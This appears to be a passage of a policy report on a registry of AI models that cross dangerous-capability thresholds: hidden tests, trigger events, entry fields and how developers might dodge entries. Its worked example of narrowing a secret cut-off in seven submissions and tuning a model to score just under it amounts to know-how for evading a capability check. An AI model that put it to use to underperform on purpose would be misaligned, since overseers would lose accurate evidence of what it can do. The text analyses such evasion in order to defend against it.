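| Cut-off | 8 networks out of 40 | How cautious the developer is | How far it must lower a score to escape |
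| Task descriptions | Imitation water companies, hacking tools, a time limit | What the developer tests for and what it leaves out | What to train the model to fail at |
| Prompts, tasks and scoring rules | The forty networks themselves | The whole method, including anything hazardous | The whole method, which makes later results hard to trust |

The biggest increase in what an entry reveals about the test comes when it adds a score to the level, because a score begins to describe the test. A crossing, a category and a level describe the model, and anyone who has read Harrow's safety framework already knows which categories and levels exist.

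The order depends on the reason for secrecy. Disclosing a cut-off of eight networks matters a great deal if the worry is tuning, but it wouldn't teach anybody to attack a water company or spoil a test by getting into training data. A description of the tasks could be harmless in one field and alarming in another, depending on how much skill a reader would need to act on it.

Facts near the top can also reveal too much about a test if they are too specific. The category "cyber" gives away nothing, but "attacks on water-treatment controls" would reveal most of what Harrow's test contains, so the fields need to be chosen carefully.

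### What repeated results give away

A single yes-or-no result reveals very little about a hidden cut-off, but several together can pin it down. Suppose a government test gives scores from 0 to 100, the secret cut-off is 37, and Harrow can estimate how its models would score. Harrow submits a model that it expects to score 50 and learns that it crossed, so the cut-off is 50 or lower. It next submits a model that it expects to score 25, the middle of the remaining range, and each further result halves that range.

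| Submission | Estimated score | Result | Where the cut-off must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Crossed | 0 to 50 |
| 2 | 25 | Not crossed | 25 to 50 |
| 3 | 37.5 | Crossed | 25 to 37.5 |
| 4 | 31.25 | Not crossed | 31.25 to 37.5 |
| 5 | 34.38 | Not crossed | 34.38 to 37.5 |
| 6 | 35.94 | Not crossed | 35.94 to 37.5 |
| 7 | 36.72 | Not crossed | 36.72 to 37.5 |

Seven answers narrow the cut-off to a range of 0.78 points (100/2^7). Harrow could then adjust a model to score 36 and avoid the safeguards.

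A real search would be harder because Harrow would need models with roughly the right scores, though copies saved at different stages of training could supply them. It would also have to estimate scores on a test it had never seen, probably by building an imitation. Chance would affect the results too. A model that can break into 22.5% of networks like Harrow's would typically score six or seven percentage points above or below that on any particular set of forty. But a test with forty tasks has only forty possible cut-offs, and six error-free answers are enough to find the right one.

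A public registry would make the search easier, because developers could use one another's results. Harrow could run its imitation test on a rival's released model and then look up whether the rival had an entry. A missing entry would count as a "no" only if Harrow knew that the government had tested the model. Listing models that were tested and did not cross would help readers judge a rival with no entry, but it would also give Harrow this information. The problem arises only where a single hidden cut-off applies to everyone. If each developer had its own test and threshold, Harrow could not use a rival's results to find its own cut-off.

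### How a hidden test wears out

Repeated results can also reveal the hidden answers themselves. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies machine-learning competitions in which participants submit answers repeatedly and a public leaderboard shows their scores. It describes an attack that needs no skill. A participant submits many sets of random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and takes the majority answer among them for each question. Each set kept was slightly better than chance on the hidden answers, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

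A simulation of the attack used 12,000 hidden answers, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The final submission scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but close to chance on the other 8,000. The method works directly on a multiple-choice quiz. On a hacking test, a developer could get a similar effect by making many versions of a model and keeping those with the scores it wanted.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals a new score only when it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. They compare the worst gap between the leaderboard and true performance under different methods, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden test items:

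- On an ordinary leaderboard, the gap can grow in proportion to (k/n)^(1/2).
- With the Ladder, it is at most of order (log k/n)^(1/3).
- With any method at all, the worst case is at least of order (log k/n)^(1/2).

Because "of order" leaves out constant factors, the formulas show how quickly the error can grow but not its exact size for a particular test. If submissions rise from 100 to 10,000 on a large enough test, the possible error on an ordinary leaderboard becomes ten times as large, while the Ladder's upper limit rises by only about 26%.

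*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a more general way to estimate how much disclosed results weaken a test. Suppose that a given model has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a misleading result by luck, and that Harrow sees some earlier results before deciding which model to submit next. If those results take k bits to write down, where one bit is one yes or no, there are at most 2^k possible sets of results, and Harrow might choose a different model after each. The chance that its choice gets a misleading result is therefore at most 2^k times the original chance. After ten yes-or-no answers, that limit is about one in a thousand. After twenty, it is above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

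Scores use up this allowance much faster than yes-or-no answers about whether a model crossed a threshold. Measured by the number of possible results, two scores from a forty-task test use more of it than ten yes-or-no answers. Each score has 41 possible values, so two scores have 1,681 possible combinations, compared with 1,024 for the ten answers.

The allowance also lasts longer if most answers are "no". Dwork and colleagues analyse a scheme that stops answering after a fixed number of yeses. There are only 211 possible sequences of twenty answers with at most two yeses, compared with more than a million if the number of yeses is unrestricted. A government test whose threshold few models crossed could therefore stay in use for a long time, but one whose threshold every new model crossed would need replacing quickly.

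Thresholdout gives participants the score on their own practice data as long as the score on the hidden data roughly agrees. Otherwise, it returns the hidden-data score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget of B such corrections. For m questions, a margin of error τ and a failure chance β, it needs on the order of ln(m/β)/τ² × min(B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))) hidden items. The number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so a participant can ask a great many as long as few of them require a correction. In a simulation with random labels, where no method could truly do better than 50%, ordinary reuse of 10,000 hidden records gave a reported accuracy of more than 63%, while Thresholdout stayed within about four points of the true accuracy.

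This mathematics can do little for a test as small as Harrow's. Blum and Hardt start from a standard formula for measuring several models when nobody has learned from earlier results. That formula requires about 300 independent tasks to score ten models to within ten points, with 95% confidence in all ten. Harrow has forty, and each takes a lot of work to build. The bounds also concern how well a score reflects true ability, so a large test could satisfy them and still reveal its cut-off after seven answers.

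### Three defences

The simplest defence is for an entry to report a coarse level and leave out the score. Blum and Hardt's attack works when published scores are accurate to within 1/√n, where n is the number of hidden answers. For 4,000 answers that is 1.6 percentage points, and Kaggle, the competition company they studied, rounded to a thousandth of a point. For forty tasks it is about 16 points, so even scores rounded to the nearest ten would be precise enough for the attack to work.

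A tester can also limit how many results it gives. Kaggle restricts how often participants can resubmit, and a government could make one determination per model and refuse to test successive near-identical versions. But a company might evade the limit by submitting through subsidiaries or sharing results with other companies. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that if one participant holds M accounts, the Ladder needs roughly M times as many hidden items to keep the same accuracy.

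The most dependable defence is to write new tasks, which makes what developers learned about the old ones much less useful. It is also the most expensive, and results from before and after the change may not be comparable. A crossing in 2027 might reflect a more capable model or an easier test. The tester would also have to move the cut-off, or developers could keep searching for it.

Human judgement also offers some protection. Harrow's committee decided without a numerical cut-off, so there was none to discover. But this makes it harder for a developer to dispute a decision, because it has no number to check.

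### Secret tests hide their own errors

People can't find mistakes in a test they can't see, and even careful test-makers make many. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to weed out bad problems, keeping 500 of 1,699 candidates after three experts reviewed each one. In 2026, it audited 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the scoring required details that were missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, it checked for features not specified in the description, and the other 5.1% had different faults.

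The sample was made up of problems that a strong model often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. Still, 82 of the 500 problems were flawed, so the rate is at least 16%. Exposure in training had also helped to hide the flaws. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model recalled the software's release notes to guess a requirement that the problem left out.

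FrontierMath fared worse, although expert mathematicians wrote and vetted it. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. It has published only 12 problems.

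Errors on this scale could make a registry wrong. A government test might have 100 questions and a cut-off of 60. If correct answers to 42 of the questions are marked wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 58 and does not reach the cut-off. The registry would then have no entry for even the most dangerous model, and nobody outside the agency could work out why.

The two audits don't prove that secrecy causes errors. SWE-bench Verified was public, and its flaws still lasted a year and a half before OpenAI's audit. In both cases, the organisation behind the test did the checking, but publishing the problems makes it easier for others to check the audit. Anybody can look at the programming problems that OpenAI called unfair and disagree, while outsiders have to trust Epoch's account of its own mistakes for nearly all of FrontierMath.

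The government's cyber benchmark will be even harder to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside experts can catch errors. Hickok adds that the administration reportedly asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments. The benchmark's secrecy has a sound purpose, so I would not conclude that it should be public. But an agency that hides a test from everyone who might correct it should expect errors like Epoch's, and it needs some form of confidential inspection.

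### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

Bank stress tests are a long-running example of a partly hidden test with published results. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how large banks would fare in a hypothetical recession. The 2026 recession included 10% unemployment and a fall of about 30% in house prices. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that the Fed publishes each bank's projected losses, revenues and capital every June. The Fed also told banks the details of the recession by mid-February, but disclosed only partial information about the models it used to estimate losses.

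Since 2020, the Fed has used the results to set an extra buffer of capital that each bank must hold. It bases the buffer on the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the imaginary recession plus four quarters of planned dividends. A bank with a bad result has to fund more of its business with shareholders' money.

The case for hiding the Fed's stress test models is that banks would game them. Suppose the models predict losses of 4% on one kind of loan and 6% on another, when both are equally risky. A bank that knew this could switch to the first kind and hold less capital without being any safer. If many banks did the same, they would all be exposed to the same mistake in the models. GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reported that critics feared such gaming when the Fed proposed publication in October 2025.

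Banks argued that they couldn't plan for or challenge a requirement set by a model they couldn't see. In December 2024, the Fed said it would propose changes, and banking groups sued it the same month for more transparency and a say in the process. In a statement quoted by *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable". According to American Banker, another governor, Stephen Miran, said the stress test had never faced the rigorous testing that disclosure and public comment would bring, an argument that also applies to hidden AI tests.

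The Federal Reserve (2025) said in a memo that the documents published under its 2025 proposal would generally include each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, and the alternatives considered. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) froze banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could correct any faults the public found. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed finalised the reforms on 30 September by six votes to one. The Fed will now ask for comments every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models.

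Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient, according to 凤凰网's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (2026), a Chinese news report. The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially altering their overall level. It also kept some protection against tuning by subjecting banks with large trading businesses to two different market shocks each year and counting the one that causes the larger loss.

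For more than a decade, the Fed published detailed bank stress test results without publishing its full models, so a registry could plausibly publish threshold crossings without disclosing its full tests. The Fed's approach came under legal attack once the results determined how much capital banks had to hold. An AI registry could face similar challenges if an entry obliged a developer to delay a release or pay for stronger security, because the developer's lawyers would want to see the test.

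However, publishing a bank stress-test model does less damage than publishing an AI test. A bank that games the Fed's equations still has to change the loans it holds, and a recession would still cause losses on those loans even if the scenario had been published. An AI model can memorise a published question and score higher without becoming more capable. The Fed's experience therefore supports explaining how an agency reaches its decisions, and the known weaknesses of its method, more than it supports releasing tasks and prompts. Whether to publish cut-offs is less clear, because a developer could aim just below one, much as a bank could exploit a known equation. The first capital requirements to reflect public comments on the models are due in 2027, so it is too early to know how much gaming will result from disclosure.

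## Deciding which event creates an entry

A law that sets up a registry must specify which event obliges a developer to file an entry. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, the cyber entry could be dated 6 August, 1 September or 3 September, depending on the rule. The rule also determines which models have an entry, because developers never reach a firm conclusion about some models and never release others.

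### Whose threshold counts

The simplest rule is to create an entry when a developer determines that its model has crossed one of the developer's own thresholds. The registry then only has to collect determinations that developers already make, and each entry matches the safeguards the company has promised. But because Anthropic has no cyberattack threshold, a model as good at hacking as Astra would get an entry if OpenAI built it but not if Anthropic did. A company can also change its thresholds whenever it likes.

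A common government threshold would treat all developers alike. The NSA's cyber threshold under Executive Order 14409 is part of a classified process, but De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that officials could publish more of it. For decades, export-control rules have included public limits, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. She wants officials to publish the capability categories that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the process for deciding. Developers could then predict, before they finished training a model, whether the government would review it.

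The comparison with encryption is limited because a model's ability to attack a well-defended network can't be counted like the bits in a key. De Mooy accepts that computing power, which can be counted, is only a screen. Developers can stay just under a limit, get more capability from each operation, or add abilities after the main training with little extra computing. They can also narrow down a secret cut-off score by submitting one model after another. A published description in words requires more judgement but reveals nothing about the test.

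Officials could also keep the developers' thresholds and map them onto common descriptions, but this can lose information. For example, the single cyber description in Rep. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act probably fits both OpenAI's Critical level and the lower High level, which is for models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. A registry that kept only the common description would show no difference between Astra and GPT-5.3-Codex, a much weaker model that OpenAI placed at High in February 2026.

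The normal trigger for an entry should probably be the developer's own threshold, with a short list of shared capability descriptions as a minimum. Anthropic would then have to file an entry for a model that met the shared cyber description. OpenAI would file under its own levels and include the matching shared description.

### Whether a precautionary designation counts

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) describes three tests: hacking-competition puzzles, a set of real flaws in web applications (CVE-Bench), and imitation networks that the model had to break into from start to finish. Each test had a "canary threshold", or warning level, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considered this necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because the imitation networks had no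 defenders who might notice and disrupt an attack. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards for that level.

Small differences in test scores can matter in such a decision. OpenAI had judged that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough to be rated High. On CVE-Bench, which the company uses to measure consistency, that model scored 87% and the newer one scored 90%. OpenAI's leadership and a panel called the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed earlier models' results alongside other evidence.

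OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the result more simply in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Anyone who read only the post would think OpenAI had confirmed that the model had reached that level. An entry therefore needs to state whether a determination is confirmed or precautionary.

A registry that accepted only confirmed determinations would have no cyber entry for GPT-5.3-Codex. Seven months after releasing the model, OpenAI still described it as one it "treated as" High. Such a registry would also reward developers for staying unsure. If early tests suggested a dangerous capability, Harrow could stop testing, apply some safeguards and truthfully report that it had confirmed nothing.

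A registry that includes precautionary designations will have some entries for models that lack the ability. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, found in its *Model Evaluation* that GPT-5.3-Codex did well on individual tasks but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, the company's test of long attacks. Irregular described OpenAI's High level as a "conservative deployment posture". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when Irregular tested Astra on CyScenarioBench months later, the model solved nine of the ten challenges at least once. Both models would belong in the registry, but their entries should show how much stronger the evidence was for Astra.

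The rule also needs a lower limit, because nobody can rule out much about an untested model. A finding could count if it rests on test results or expert assessments and leads the developer to apply the safeguards for that level. This wording would have covered OpenAI's August finding on Astra, which a narrower rule might have missed. Help Net Security reported at the time that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical and was still evaluating it. But Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was already slowing the model's development, as its framework required.

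Developers can later confirm or withdraw a precautionary designation. Astra has one in biology and chemistry, where it passed OpenAI's thresholds on three of the four tests for High capability. OpenAI suspects that two of those tests have become too easy to be informative, and thinks further laboratory studies might change its conclusion. If they do, OpenAI should amend the entry, and the registry should keep the original determination and its date.

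### When the clock starts

Astra went from strong test results to public release in about a month. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days, that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the threshold, and on 3 September it began the release. The table shows the cyber entry each rule would have produced for Astra and for GPT-5.3-Codex.

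| Event that creates the entry | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First strong test result | Early August; OpenAI gave no exact date | Before 5 February; no date published |
| Finding that the developer cannot rule out the level | 6 August: Critical, precautionary | By 5 February: High, precautionary |
| Confirmed determination | 1 September: Critical | No entry |
| Release | 3 September: Critical | 5 February: High, if precautionary designations count |

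A test result gives the earliest warning, but somebody has to decide which result counts as a crossing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed ones. Its experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser without giving it any ideas. The model succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. In separate tests, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI based its conclusion on all its evidence, and no single score could have served as the crossing.

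Release is the easiest event for outsiders to verify, but it comes late. A registry that created entries at release would have recorded Astra 28 days after OpenAI's first finding and would never record a model its developer kept in-house.

A determination is the best trigger of the three, as long as precautionary determinations count. It has a date and an identifiable decision-maker, and it doesn't require the registry to publish a score. But the date must be defined carefully. OpenAI's announcement dates the August conclusion to the night of the 6th, while a later OpenAI post dates the determination to the 7th. On 1 September, the company also announced what it "now" believed, without giving the date of its decision. An entry should therefore list the decision date separately from any announcement date.

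### Whether internal use counts

In its rules for Astra, OpenAI treats the model as potentially dangerous even before the public can use it. The company considers two ways the model could cause severe cyber harm: a malicious person could use it, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody authorised. The second could happen during development, so the safeguards for the Critical level start then.

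A registry that excluded internal use would have omitted most of the period in which these safeguards first applied. In August, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and began monitoring all of the model's tool use. It also required new Astra models to pass an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use them widely as coding agents.

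The main objection is commercial: rivals could learn from an entry that an unreleased model exists and roughly what it can do. This is a good reason to limit who sees the entry at first, but officials can still receive it. The rule would also have to leave developers free to test, since they save many copies of a model during training and can't convene a committee for each one. They could decide whether a model has crossed a threshold before staff first use it widely, and sooner if a test triggers a warning.

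### When a new version needs a new entry

On 22 September, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the same family as Astra. It treats both as High in cyber, a level below Astra. Each model needs its own entry, because a single entry for "GPT-6" would have been wrong for two of the three.

A week later, OpenAI added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The product was new, but Astra already had a Critical determination, so a second entry would have counted the same crossing twice. Different access settings do not justify a new entry either. Astra's published hacking results come from a version for vetted defenders that has fewer restrictions than the default, but both versions use the same underlying model. A change to a product or its safeguards should therefore lead to an amendment at most.

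New tools are a harder case because they can make an existing model more capable. If better tools let Harrow-3 break into thirty networks instead of nine, Harrow should have to make a new determination, even though it hasn't changed the model's weights. It would file a new entry if the model had reached a higher level, and otherwise amend the old one. A rule based on how much extra training a model had received would miss this case, as well as the cheap changes after training that De Mooy warns about.

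Many new models inherit a designation from earlier ones. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology and chemistry, as it had the other GPT-5 models, and applied the same safeguards. In such cases, a short entry that refers to the earlier model would be enough and would avoid near-duplicate entries.

Companies can also modify models that somebody else built. Moran's bill would cover a company that fine-tunes a covered model (trains it further, usually on a narrower set of data) if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the change causes the model to meet a threshold. This would put the duty on the company that added the dangerous ability, but that company may know far less than the original developer about how to test for it.

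### How developers could avoid an entry

A developer has good reasons to want to avoid an entry. When OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended its monitoring, which it estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Many of its research tasks also had to wait until they met the new security rules. A company that expected these consequences might try to delay or avoid a determination.

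#### Rewriting the threshold

Harrow could change its cyber threshold from breaking into one industrial network to breaking into several at once. Harrow-4 might then have no entry even though it is a better hacker than Harrow-3. Outsiders could spot the change by comparing versions of Harrow's framework, if they could still find the old ones.

Developers also have honest reasons to change their tests. By September, OpenAI had retired two tests for the High level, CVE-Bench and an internal set of hacking puzzles, because they had become too easy. In biology, it was replacing two of its three tests for the Critical level with three new ones. It found the threshold scores for the new tests difficult to set, consulted 14 outside experts, and expects to change the scores as it learns more. An outsider who saw only the new threshold scores couldn't tell whether the company had made the level harder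 to reach.

The registry should record every change to a threshold, with the old and new wording, the date and the reason. For the first model after a change, the developer should also report whether the model would have crossed the old threshold. OpenAI did something close to this in biology when it ran the retired tests on Astra one last time. The model scored below the marks on both the old and new tests, so the change did not affect the outcome.

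#### Postponing the test

Harrow could also start using Harrow-3 in March and schedule the cyber test for August. Until the test, there would be no result, determination or entry, and the registry would look the same as if the model were harmless.

To prevent this, the registry could require a status report for every covered model before wide internal use and again before release. For each capability category, the developer would choose one of four answers: crossed, treated as crossed as a precaution, tested and not crossed, or not tested. OpenAI already publishes negative results. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* and the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* each describe a model that was very capable in cybersecurity but did not reach High. Astra's system card reports that the model fell short of High in AI self-improvement.

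"Not tested" would be the most useful of the four answers, because a list of crossings doesn't show when a test was never run. For a secret government test, only officials should see "tested and not crossed", because that answer hints at where the cut-off is. A developer could also run a weak test and report that its model had not crossed the threshold, which only an inspection of the evidence could reveal.

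#### Delaying the decision

Harrow's committee could receive the test results on 2 March and keep asking for more analysis until September. Signs of this would include a long gap between the first strong result and the decision, or strict new security for a model that the committee hadn't yet said had crossed a threshold.

OpenAI took 26 days to go from its first finding on Astra to a confirmed determination. It had already announced the finding and used the time to run more tests, so this doesn't look like stalling. But if only confirmed determinations created an entry, another developer could take just as long, or much longer, without telling anyone about its first finding.

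Counting precautionary designations gives developers much less reason to delay a decision, and a deadline would give them even less. Developers already set warning levels, such as OpenAI's canary thresholds and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. A rule might give a developer 14 days to reach a decision after a model passes a warning level, and then count the model as a precautionary crossing until the developer decides otherwise. Some of these default entries would turn out to be wrong, but they would be temporary and clearly marked. Developers might respond by setting their warning levels higher, so the log of threshold changes would have to include warning levels too.

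Moran's bill sets no deadline for a developer to reach a conclusion, since its seven-day period starts only once the developer has formed a belief. It allows fines of up to $2 million and counts each day of a continuing violation as a separate offence. Those fines could be severe for a developer that hid a conclusion but would be hard to apply to one that had carefully avoided reaching any.

#### Making caution look bad

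The status reports would also help a cautious developer. Readers would see "treated as crossed as a precaution" for Harrow-3 and "not tested" for its rival, which is a fairer comparison than an entry for one and none for the other.

Besides limiting how governments can use a report, Moran's bill would stop courts from admitting it as evidence against the developer that filed it. Officials could still use the report to enforce the reporting law or to prevent a danger to the public. The protection would lower the legal risk of reporting honestly, but it conflicts with one of the main uses of a registry. If Harrow filed an entry and then ignored the safeguards in its own framework, officials would have to prove the crossing from another source. I would protect a developer from punishment for crossing a threshold, but let officials use the entry to check whether it had put the promised safeguards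 in place.

### The four-day rule for cyberattacks on public companies

US securities law also has a reporting duty that starts with a company's own judgement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2023) requires public companies to disclose material cyber incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for reporting important events between regular financial reports. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. After discovering an incident, the company must decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material. If the company decides that it is, it must file within four business days of that decision.

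The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* says a company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact. Under an instruction in the SEC rule, companies need not give technical details about their systems, weaknesses or planned response if those details would hinder the fix. A registry could adopt a similar instruction for details that would expose a test.

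The rule also allows a delay if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and notifies the SEC in writing. The delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances involving national security, the Attorney General can add another 60 days. Any further delay requires an order from the SEC.

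A four-business-day deadline would have worked well for Astra only if precautionary designations started the clock. If the clock had started on 6 August, OpenAI's filing would have been due on 12 August, about three weeks before release. If it had started on 1 September, a weekend and Labor Day would have pushed the deadline to 8 September, five days after release.

#### What companies filed

Companies have often reported cyber incidents without using the mandatory item, Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules* counts 80 Form 8-K filings about cyber incidents by 54 companies between December 2023 and early 2025, only 26 of them under Item 1.05. Many companies instead use Item 8.01, which covers other events and has no four-day deadline. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* reports that companies increasingly use Item 8.01 for incidents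 they don't consider material, and that SEC guidance showed them how to do so.

The guide *Cybersecurity Incidents* gives two examples from 2026. Upbound Group used Item 8.01 for incidents that it called "not material" based on the facts so far, and promised to reconsider if the facts changed. River Financial Corp filed under Item 1.05 on 25 June and amended the filing three times. River Financial's approach suits a registry better because it keeps the early report and later corrections in one record. If preliminary findings had a separate, optional channel, an AI developer could leave a model there indefinitely, so precautionary and confirmed crossings should go in the same register.

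These counts can't show how many material incidents companies failed to report. A VikingCloud survey of 200 cybersecurity experts suggests that some incidents never reach the people who decide whether to report them. Austin's *Whose data breach is it anyway?* reports that 48% of security leaders in the survey had chosen not to tell their leadership about at least one material incident within the year. VikingCloud sells security services and the sample was small, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But the same thing could happen at Harrow if an engineer saw nine successful break-ins and never told the safety committee. A registry's rules should therefore require staff to pass on any result above a warning level, and require the developer to record the date they did so.

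An AI registry would need this backstop more than the SEC does. Outsiders, such as customers whose data criminals put up for sale, often notice a cyberattack and may expose a company that stays silent. When Harrow-3 breaks into an imitation water company in Harrow's laboratory, nobody outside Harrow notices.

#### The rule's uncertain future

Companies were still filing under Item 1.05 in the summer of 2026, but the rule has powerful opponents. SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda opposed its adoption in July 2023. LexBlog reports that the commission has since gained a Republican-appointed majority and a new chair, Paul Atkins. A joint petition asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05, and the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* lists letters from a bank, manufacturers and consumer groups dated between May and July 2025.

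In January 2026, Atkins asked for comments on reforming the SEC's wider rules on cyber disclosure. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association and four other groups responded in April by asking the SEC to drop Item 1.05 and return to its older approach, under which companies disclose material incidents according to general principles. If the item stays, the groups want explicit legal protection for what companies disclose under it.

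An AI registry whose trigger existed only in an agency's regulations could face the same uncertainty after a change of leadership. Congress could put the trigger in the statute, including the duty to report precautionary designations, since the duty to report a determination should rarely need to change. It could leave the descriptions of dangerous capabilities to regulators, because those will need frequent updates as models improve.

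## Choosing the fields and how finely to describe a capability

Regulators who design the entry form have to decide what to ask and how much detail each answer should contain. The form below has thirteen fields. A developer that has just made a determination should already know nearly all the answers.

| Field | Use | Risk | Recommended form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Links an entry to its amendments and to other reports on the model | A coded or consecutive number can give away a hidden entry | Random number |
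| Developer | Tells officials whom to call and who owes the safeguards | Rivals learn that a company has an unreleased model | Legal name and a contact |
| Model and version | Shows which products the finding covers | A code name can reveal a planned product | All public names, or a temporary label before release, plus the exact internal version |
| Date of determination | Starts the deadlines for safeguards | Very little | Calendar date, separate from any announcement date |
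| Capability category | Tells officials which agency needs to act | A narrow category describes the test | One of five broad categories, with the developer's own name for it |
| Level | Shows which safeguards the developer has promised | Readers may equate different companies' levels | Developer's own level, with the threshold's wording and the framework version |
| Basis | Separates firm findings from cautious ones | Readers may ignore the distinction | Measured, precautionary or government-determined |
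| Who determined it | Makes somebody answerable for the decision | Individual staff could face pressure | Name of the committee or agency, not of its members |
| Outside review | Shows whether anyone independent was involved | Readers may mistake a narrow test for approval | Name of the reviewer and what it examined |
| Deployment state | Shows who can use the capability | Rivals learn about commercial plans | One of six fixed states |
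| Safeguards | Lets officials compare measures with promises | Attackers learn what they have to get around | List of general types, without settings or success rates |
| Next review | Keeps old findings from standing forever | Very little | Date no more than six months away |
| Amendments | Preserves the history of the finding | Frequent corrections can look like failures | Dated log that keeps the old text |

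### Identifying the model

A registry needs a way to refer to a model whose name is still secret. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a similar problem with chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), it keeps an inventory of chemicals in commercial use, and a company can ask it to keep a substance's exact identity confidential. According to EPA, a confidentiality claim can protect even the fact that the substance exists. EPA's *Assignment and Application of the "Unique Identifier" Under TSCA Section 14* (2017) explains that Congress amended the law to require a "unique identifier" for the substance whenever EPA approves such a claim. EPA uses a plain number because the law doesn't allow the identifier to be the chemical's real identity or a name that describes its structure.

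EPA must apply the number consistently to all information about the substance, including information that isn't confidential (EPA 2018). This can reveal a secret chemical's identity. Suppose the number 4471 stands for a secret chemical, and a public study names that chemical. If EPA prints 4471 on the study, anyone can work out what the number means. EPA found drawbacks in both solutions it suggested in May 2017, and it proposed a third in February 2018.

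Harrow could expose itself in the same way by quoting its registry number in a public incident report that names Harrow-3. To prevent this, the registry could issue a temporary number for public use until Harrow announces the model. Officials would keep the list that matches the temporary number to the permanent one.

Entry numbers should also be random. If the public can see entries 16, 17 and 19, they will guess that entry 18 exists and is secret. Labels often reveal more than their writers expect. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, a model had to find which of five candidate protein designs would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions of the model worked out that only one would, because an identifier in the test software contained "single_true".

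Even a public model name can cause confusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of one underlying model that differ only in their safeguards. A crossing concerns what the model can do without safeguards, so one entry should list both names. The form must also allow for crossings that don't belong to any single model, such as the one on AI research that Anthropic declared in November.

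### Naming the capability

Five broad categories would cover most of the ones developers already use: cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automation of AI research; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. With narrower categories, some developers would have to report findings they haven't made. Google DeepMind groups all four kinds of weapon together. OpenAI has one category for biological and chemical threats, but it concentrates on biological tests and uses them as indicators for both. If the form had separate boxes for biology and chemistry, OpenAI would have to guess at the chemistry answer or build new tests.

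However, a health agency couldn't tell from the broad category whether to prepare for a virus or a nerve agent. Adding the developer's own name for the category would sometimes help, though not in OpenAI's case.

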